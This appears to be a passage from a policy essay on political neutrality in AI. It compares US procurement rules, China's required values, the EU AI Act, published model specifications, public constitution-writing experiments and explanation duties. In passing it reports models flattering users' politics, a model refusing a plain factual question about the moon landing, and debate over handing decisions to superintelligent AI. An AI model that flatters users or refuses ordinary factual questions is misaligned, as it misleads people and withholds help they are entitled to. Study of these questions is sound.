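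Some officials also had doubts about Grok. *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (Wall Street Journal, 2026) reports that Grok stayed off USAi, a site where federal employees can try different models, largely because of safety concerns. The Pentagon still added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, a platform for more than three million military and civilian staff, on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Senator Warren's office has also objected to Grok in classified systems, but M-26-04 exempts national security systems and only encourages agencies to apply it to them.

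Kratsios told the Senate that the consequences of selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". Under the executive order, a vendor must pay to remove its model if an agency cancels the contract over a violation the vendor didn't fix. GSA's final clause caps that payment at 25% of the affected order, which would be about ten cents on an order worth $0.42. Losing future federal business would hurt vendors far more, but that threat works only if they believe the government will carry it out. Hickok wrote in March 2026 that the administration had taken no such action.

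### Free speech and retaliation

A government is normally entitled to choose its suppliers. A ministry doesn't violate free speech, for example, by buying one encyclopedia instead of another. The danger is that a government will use its buying power to punish a company for its opinions, or to change what the company tells everyone else.

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and made the dispute public. Trump then banned its products across the government, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. In August 2026, federal judge Rita Lin ruled that this was retaliation that violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). She accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose its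 AI vendor but held that the broader measures were "illegal and baseless".

The ruling shows why vague terms matter, although it wasn't about Executive Order 14319. The government had attacked Anthropic openly, which made the motive easier to establish. If an agency dropped a critic's model after a secret test for "ideological content", the company would find it much harder to prove retaliation. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told Will that the phrase could become code for refusing to work with companies whose content officials dislike.

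The effect on other customers is harder to assess. The order concerns how a developer built the model, and developers usually sell versions of the same model to agencies and the public. A company that wants federal contracts might therefore change the model for everyone. In 2013, the Supreme Court ruled that the government couldn't make groups adopt its view on prostitution as a condition of receiving money to fight AIDS. Developers might cite that case if an agency demanded changes to their public products. The government could answer that developers can make a separate version, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Mil for the Pentagon.

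Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks GSA's final wording leaves less room for political misuse than the drafts did. He still warns that an administration with a political agenda could read "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" broadly. Any rule about truth has this weakness, but a vendor accused of inaccuracy can at least point to evidence, a defence it lacks when accused of being ideological.

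### China's required values

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since 15 August 2023, require providers and users to uphold "core socialist values" rather than neutrality. The Communist Party officially lists 12 of these values, including patriotism, harmony, equality, democracy and freedom. Few people would object to most of these words. The measures also impose more specific restrictions, banning content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image or undermines national unity.

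The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, regardless of who buys them. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must also complete a security assessment and register its algorithm. Someone in China who dislikes the approved values can't just switch to a lawful competitor with different ones, whereas the American order leaves private customers free to use any model.

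A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024 explains how to test for compliance. Developers need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must pass. They also need a list of questions the model should refuse and a list of questions it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample from the first list but no more than 5% of a sample from the second. The second list includes questions about China's political system and history, so a developer can't comply by making its chatbot avoid politics and must instead get it to give acceptable answers.

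China's test has clear pass marks, which GSA's clause lacks. Ease of measurement is a poor reason to prefer a rule, though, because a government that knows which answers it wants can list them and count how often a model gives them. Neutrality has to be defined before it can be measured, and the American documents mostly do not define it.

The Chinese rules may be one reason DeepSeek's model sided with the Chinese government in Alali and colleagues' study. Even if this bias came from the model's training text, a developer that needs official approval has a reason not to correct it.

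### The EU's duties for election systems

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates systems according to their purpose and risk. It classes an AI system as high-risk if its provider (roughly, the developer) intends it to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. This category excludes tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software that plans a campaign's leaflet routes.

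High-risk systems are allowed, but the provider must assess and reduce risks, check the training data for bias, keep technical records, build in human oversight and register the system in an EU database. Deployers must follow the instructions, assign trained people to supervise the system and keep its logs. A public body must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before using one. None of these duties requires the system to be balanced. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

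These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's "digital omnibus", a package of amendments, postpones them to 2 December 2027. Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Since August 2026, it has also required providers to make sure that people know when they are talking to a machine, unless it is obvious.

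Like the American order, the Act's high-risk category depends on intention. The order's test is whether the developer meant to put a political judgement into the answers, while the Act's is what the provider says the product is for. A chatbot that a party builds to win over undecided voters clearly qualifies as high-risk. A general-purpose chatbot that recommends a party when someone asks may not, if its developer markets it as an everyday assistant. The Dutch data protection regulator wants voting advice from such chatbots to meet the high-risk requirements, but a developer could answer that it never intended its product to influence votes.

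The two systems can also conflict. If a developer changes a model to meet the EU's requirements on bias, an American agency can ask about the change under M-26-04. The agency would not necessarily object, but a company might reasonably worry that US officials will see changes made to comply with EU law as ideological.

### Neutrality and the government's own view

A government doesn't have to be neutral about everything. A health department may tell its chatbot to recommend vaccination, just as it may print posters recommending it. Citizens know whose advice they are getting and can vote for a different government. It becomes a problem when officials present their own position as neutral.

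One way to check a neutrality rule is to replace its examples with the other side's. If a future president kept the order's wording but changed "such as DEI" to "such as nationalism", many of the current order's supporters would call this an attack on their views, with some justification. M-26-04's version names no ideology, so it would read the same under either president. That makes it the better rule, although a biased official could still apply it unfairly.

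China's measures openly fail this check because their purpose is to protect one party's rule. The EU's election provisions pass it more easily because they impose the same duties on a socialist campaign's chatbot as on a conservative one's. The provisions do reflect values, since they are based on the EU's list of fundamental rights, but they let each party decide its own message.

A neutrality rule should also bind the government that makes it. The American ban on encoding partisan judgements applies to developers, but agencies can write their own system prompts, and M-26-04 encourages them to ask for tools that let them do so. An agency could buy a model that passed every test and then instruct it to describe the president's policies favourably to anyone who asked about benefits. The government could close this gap by publishing the system prompts of its public chatbots and holding those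 prompts to the standard it sets for vendors.

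## Who may decide which values AI holds

Even if a rule about AI's values is sensible, people may still question anyone's right to impose it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argues that even the correct moral theory wouldn't settle this question. He starts from the idea that people hold reasonable but conflicting beliefs about how to live, which the political philosopher John Rawls called the fact of reasonable pluralism. Someone who had discovered the truth about morality therefore couldn't expect to convince everyone by evidence and argument. Building that truth into AI would impose it on people who reject it, and Gabriel thinks that with powerful technology this could become a form of domination.

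He looks instead for a fair way to choose principles without moral agreement. One option is to use principles that people with very different outlooks already share. Human rights are his main candidate, because African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions all contain arguments for them. Almost everyone supports a right to protection from violence, but that right gives a chatbot no guidance on most requests. Rights to goods such as health care would give more guidance but have less support. Human rights also leave many political disputes open, such as abortion, where one side appeals to a woman's right to control her body and the other to a right to life.

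Gabriel also considers Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or their place in society. He suggests that they would want AI to be safe and open to human control, and might insist that it benefit the worst-off. But nobody can actually forget their beliefs and place in society, so someone has to judge what people would choose if they did, and that person might well work for an AI company.

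Voting avoids this problem because real people make the choice. Gabriel distinguishes between a principle that good reasons support and one that people have actually endorsed. Endorsement can make a principle legitimate, meaning that it binds even those who voted against it. He accepts that voting has difficulties, such as whether individuals or states should vote, and that no method of combining people's rankings meets every reasonable condition. He also thinks that less powerful systems may not need endorsement. A chatbot that suggests recipes probably doesn't, but there is a stronger case for requiring it when a chatbot explains ballot measures to millions of voters.

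### Developers decide and publish

Developers currently make most decisions about which values AI holds, and some publish the results. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains the change by saying that models need to understand people's values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

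The model should be objective on political questions by default. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users and deployers can ask it to take a particular perspective, but it shouldn't assume they want one just because they would probably like to hear it. For example, it can write a speech against a tax for a user who requests one, but if she only asks how the tax works, it should answer objectively, even if her earlier chats suggest that she would enjoy an attack on it.

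OpenAI hasn't fully achieved this. In the days after the revision, the Princeton researchers found that ChatGPT's memory moved answers slightly towards the user's party. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company admits its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec.

Anthropic's counterpart is *Claude's constitution*. Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith report that Askell wrote most of it and Carlsmith wrote parts of many sections, with contributions from other people and several Claude models. *Claude's constitution* compares Claude's role to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant. It says Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive issues, but should state the facts plainly where the evidence is clear. Anthropic wants people across the political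 spectrum to see Claude as fair and trustworthy.

OpenAI and Anthropic therefore ask for similar behaviour on politics, but in different ways. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes OpenAI's document as a set of rules for action and Anthropic's as more concerned with character and virtue.

Leaving the decision to developers has practical advantages. Somebody has to set a default, and the developer can test one on thousands of questions and correct it within days. Publishing the principles also gives outsiders something definite to criticise. Mowshowitz compared OpenAI's old and new Specs and noticed that the company had removed sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious. OpenAI called this deleting style guidance, but he objected that loving humanity is not a matter of style.

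People can read a published decision without having any say in it. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) argues against concentrating control of AI in a few hands, yet OpenAI's own staff write the Spec and set the limits within which everyone else can adjust the model. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's document doesn't specify who is in charge of changes or who has to approve them. He agrees that it is too early to make the text hard to amend, but a company could name the people who approve amendments without making the process harder. The comparison with judges and civil servants has the same weakness, because they get their authority from a public appointment, while Claude gets its authority from a company.

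Anthropic wrote the constitution mainly for Claude to read. The legal scholar Yuval Shany criticizes this choice in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* because he thinks it plays down the constitution's effects on people. OpenAI, by contrast, wrote its Spec primarily for human readers.

Even a careful reader can't learn everything from these documents. Few people would object to OpenAI's five values, but as Mowshowitz points out, they often conflict, and many of the new examples are too easy to show what the model should do in a hard case. The documents also don't show what instructions a deployer has added. In the previous version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) told models to keep those instructions private by default. Models weren't supposed to follow them in a way that misled the user, except when the instructions were marked as confidential.

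Defenders of this approach can reply that newspapers choose their editorial line without a vote, and that government control over a chatbot's opinions would be more dangerous than company control. China's rules make this a serious argument. It works best for a product that people choose freely and can easily leave, and less well when a benefits office chooses the model, because that model, unlike a newspaper's editorial line, can affect whether people are able to pay their rent.

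### The public decides

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tested whether members of the public could write a model's principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region but not selected by race, and screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online tool in which people vote on one another's short statements. Each had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding any. Together, the participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

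The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275. Software then sorted participants into two groups that tended to vote alike. To score a statement, the researchers multiplied the estimated share of each group that agreed with it:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own principles at the time. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723, which a statement would reach if about 85% of each of the two groups supported it.

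This rule differs from a majority vote. Suppose group A contains two-thirds of the participants. A statement with 99% support in group A and 70% in group B has about 89% support overall, but it scores 0.69 and fails. A statement with 86% support in both groups has less support overall, but it scores 0.74 and passes.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises the objection that the process is still a kind of majority rule. This is partly unfair, since the formula gives each of the two groups something close to a veto. But the formula protects only groups that the software finds. If 5% of the participants, spread evenly across both groups, rejected a statement that everyone else accepted, the statement would score 0.90 and pass easily.

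About half of the ideas in the public's principles also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's list put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for disabled people, and it more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each list and kept everything else the same. The two models scored almost equally on general knowledge (72.3% for the public's model and 72.4% for the other) and on school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the difference was particularly large for disability.

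The effect on the models' politics was smaller. Neither model was closer than the other to conservatives or liberals, relative to the rest of the political spectrum. The public's model matched every group's opinions two to three percentage points less closely, probably because it declined more often to give an opinion. But it answered more readily when the evidence was clear. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why scientists think the landing was real, while the model trained on Anthropic's principles refused to answer.

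The experiment showed that ordinary people can write workable principles, but the researchers still influenced the result. They wrote the 21 opening statements, decided what was irrelevant, set the cut-off and turned each statement into an instruction for the model. They had no direct way to measure whether the models followed the principles, and they didn't ask participants what to do when two principles conflict. The scoring rule discards whatever people disagree about, so it can select "be unbiased" but not a position on abortion.

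OpenAI tried another method in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between five and twenty prompts and ranked four possible answers to each. They didn't have to read the Spec. Instead, OpenAI had a version of GPT-5 rank the same answers according to the Spec, then compared the two rankings. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time.

That average doesn't show which topics people disagreed with the Spec about, which is the most important result for democratic use. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. People agreed with the Spec about honesty and fairness in general, but disagreed with it more often about what the model should say about politics.

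OpenAI used the results to draft changes to the Spec, but its own staff chose to adopt some, postpone others and reject the rest. It said it was less likely to accept changes to the highest-ranking rules. It didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. OpenAI lists legitimacy among the project's weaknesses, because automated steps are hard to interpret. For the October 2026 revision, the company asked the public where they disagreed, according to Constantin. Anyone can respond to an open invitation, but those who do are unlikely to be typical of ChatGPT users.

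OpenAI had some reason to keep the final say. It points out that participants judged single answers and weren't asked to think about wider risks, such as someone using a permissive rule to run mass political persuasion. The public can also be wrong, and Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality because people in the past accepted serious injustices. It is also unclear which public should decide, since Americans would be choosing the defaults for users in Kenya and Japan.

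These are good reasons for a slower and better-informed process, and people can handle hard questions if they have time. For example, 99 randomly chosen citizens in Ireland heard evidence about abortion over several weekends in 2016 and 2017 and recommended a more liberal law. In 2018, about 66% of voters voted to repeal the constitutional ban. The assembly only gave advice, and the referendum made the change legitimate. A developer could likewise let an assembly decide a few defaults, and promise either to adopt its decisions or to publish its reasons for refusing. The promise matters because a poll that the company can ignore is closer to market research than to a vote. Tools such as the Habermas Machine might make this process cheaper.

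### Many models compete

Users could instead choose among models with openly different values. That would suit a society whose members disagree, since a Catholic and a socialist could each use a model that reflects their outlook without imposing it on the other. Buyl and colleagues, who compared models from different countries, see some merit in this and suggest that regulators might do better to prevent monopolies than to enforce neutrality.

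Some of the competitors could be public. In September 2025, the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released Apertus, a language model in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They published the model, its training data and the code that produced it, so outsiders can examine choices that most companies keep secret. About 40% of the training text was in languages other than English, including Swiss German and Romansh. The team based its charter for controversial topics on Swiss traditions such as neutrality and consensus.

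The public doesn't necessarily choose the values of a publicly built model. Researchers wrote the charter for Apertus, the Swiss model, and no referendum approved it, though Switzerland holds several a year. But a parliament that pays for a model can question its developers and cut their funding, which it can't do to OpenAI. Apertus is far less capable than the leading commercial models, so most people have little reason to switch to it for its values alone.

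Only a few companies can afford to build the most capable models, and competition among them has not produced much political variety, since nearly all the models researchers have tested lean left by default. Many products with different names also run on the same underlying model, so a city that compares three chatbots may be comparing one model with three different system prompts.

New competitors don't have to train a model from scratch, though. Wachter and colleagues made left- and right-leaning copies of ChatGPT 3.5 with further training, which costs a tiny fraction of what pretraining does. A church, trade union or political party could do the same with an open model. This makes real variety in AI values possible, as long as some developers keep releasing good open models.

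The other worry is that people will pick whichever model agrees with them. Velez and colleagues' experiment gives this some support. People liked a chatbot less when it secretly argued against their view, though they didn't use it any less. If developers compete for such users, a model that tells people they are wrong may lose customers to one that flatters them.

People already choose newspapers that share their politics, and few supporters of democracy would forbid it. But thousands of people read the same newspaper, so rivals can quote it and readers can complain about it. If a chatbot adapts its answers to each user, nobody else sees them or can challenge them. Developers could reduce this risk by offering political perspectives as settings that users choose and outsiders can test, rather than having the model infer each user's politics.

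Competition also doesn't help people who don't choose the model. Someone claiming asylum in Britain can't ask the Home Office to use Apertus instead of GPT-4o to summarise her interview.

### Reasons, appeals and decisions without AI

The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in "Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation" (2024) that people who govern others through algorithms owe the public an explanation. For the people they govern, whether officials must justify how they use a model may matter more than whose values it has.

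Lazar starts from the claim that computer systems create new power over people and strengthen existing power. He thinks good results alone don't justify this power. The right people must also hold it and follow proper procedures. In his view, reasonably competent members of the community must also be able to find out whether those in power are meeting these standards, which is possible only if the powerful can explain how they make decisions. He concludes that an authority shouldn't use a system it can't explain to govern, even if its decisions are good.

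Lazar thinks officials owe at least some explanations to the community as a whole, because it authorises them to act. This differs from the familiar idea that a person refused a loan deserves to know why. Even if each welfare applicant in Amsterdam had learned which inputs raised their Smart Check score, only the city as a whole could judge whether officials should have been scoring applicants at all. To do that, it needed to know about the system before the pilot began.

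One objection is that human officials are opaque too. If an unexplained model made fewer mistakes than they did, rejecting it would subject more people to wrongful investigations for the sake of an explanation most of them would never read.

Lazar's demand is easier to meet than this suggests, because a city can explain much of what the public needs to know without tracing every calculation inside the model. It can say what its score predicts, where the training records came from, who chose the cut-off and how many innocent people are flagged. Amsterdam released most of this information, and journalists used it to find serious faults. The Home Office hasn't even published the prompt for its asylum summaries. On Lazar's view, this secrecy would be a reason to stop using the tool even if every summary were accurate.

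Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has given individuals some protection by restricting decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where the law allows a company to make such decisions to carry out a contract, for example, people can contest them and ask for a human review. The rule leaves a gap because an official may simply approve whatever the system recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023 by ruling that a German credit agency's score could itself count as an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on it.

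The AI Act goes further for many high-risk systems by letting someone seriously affected by a decision ask the deployer to explain what part the system played in it. Neither law gives the public the general explanation that Lazar wants, and a right to appeal does little for people who don't know that a system was involved.

Some decisions may be unsuitable for AI even if people are given reasons and can appeal. The Dutch data protection regulator took this view of voting advice when it asked companies to block their chatbots from giving it. But a voter who can't get a recommendation from a chatbot may choose with less information, or ask a friend who knows less. Explaining manifestos without recommending a party, as Wahl.Chat does, seems better for that case.

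In November 2026, AI company leaders argued publicly about whether humanity should hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think it will, and in many cases should. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both argued for keeping humans in charge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek, and said that AI should stay subject to democratic processes.

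Gabriel's argument applies here even if such an AI would judge better than any official. Better judgement would be a good reason to ask for the AI's advice, but wouldn't give the AI, or the company that trained it, a right to rule people who hadn't agreed to it. OpenAI takes a similar position in its revised Spec, warning in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz that a model which privately decides "what future society should choose" undermines human agency. But keeping humans in charge doesn't settle which humans should decide, and could still leave power with a few executives.

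### One question about abortion law

Suppose a country is about to vote on whether to allow abortion up to 12 weeks, and a voter asks a chatbot what the law is now and how she should vote. The chatbot should describe the current law accurately, whoever decides its values. The four approaches differ in how it might respond to her second question and in what she can do if she dislikes the response.

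| Approach | What she might get | What she can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers decide and publish | Both sides' arguments, or a case for one side if she asks for it | Complain to the developer or stop using the product |
| The public decides | Much the same, because the public also wanted impartiality | Take part in the next revision, or vote on it |
| Many models compete | A recommendation, if she chose a church's model or a feminist group's | Choose another model |
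| Limits on use | The text of the proposal and links to official sources, with no voting advice | Ask her representatives to change the limits |

Public input can affect later changes to a model's values, even if the first two replies are identical and the expense seems to have made no difference. Suppose the developer then decides that its model should defend or oppose abortion rights as a matter of principle. If the developer has the final say, the voter may learn of the change from a list of revisions, whereas if the public has the final say, the developer needs its agreement first. Gabriel's distinction between a justified principle and an endorsed one matters most when the people in charge change their minds.

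The stakes would be higher if a hospital used AI to decide whether a woman met the legal conditions for an abortion. A balanced summary of the debate wouldn't help her, and if the legal limit were 12 weeks, she couldn't wait months for an appeal. She would need a doctor who could explain the decision and overrule the system within days. If the hospital couldn't provide one, it shouldn't use AI for the decision.
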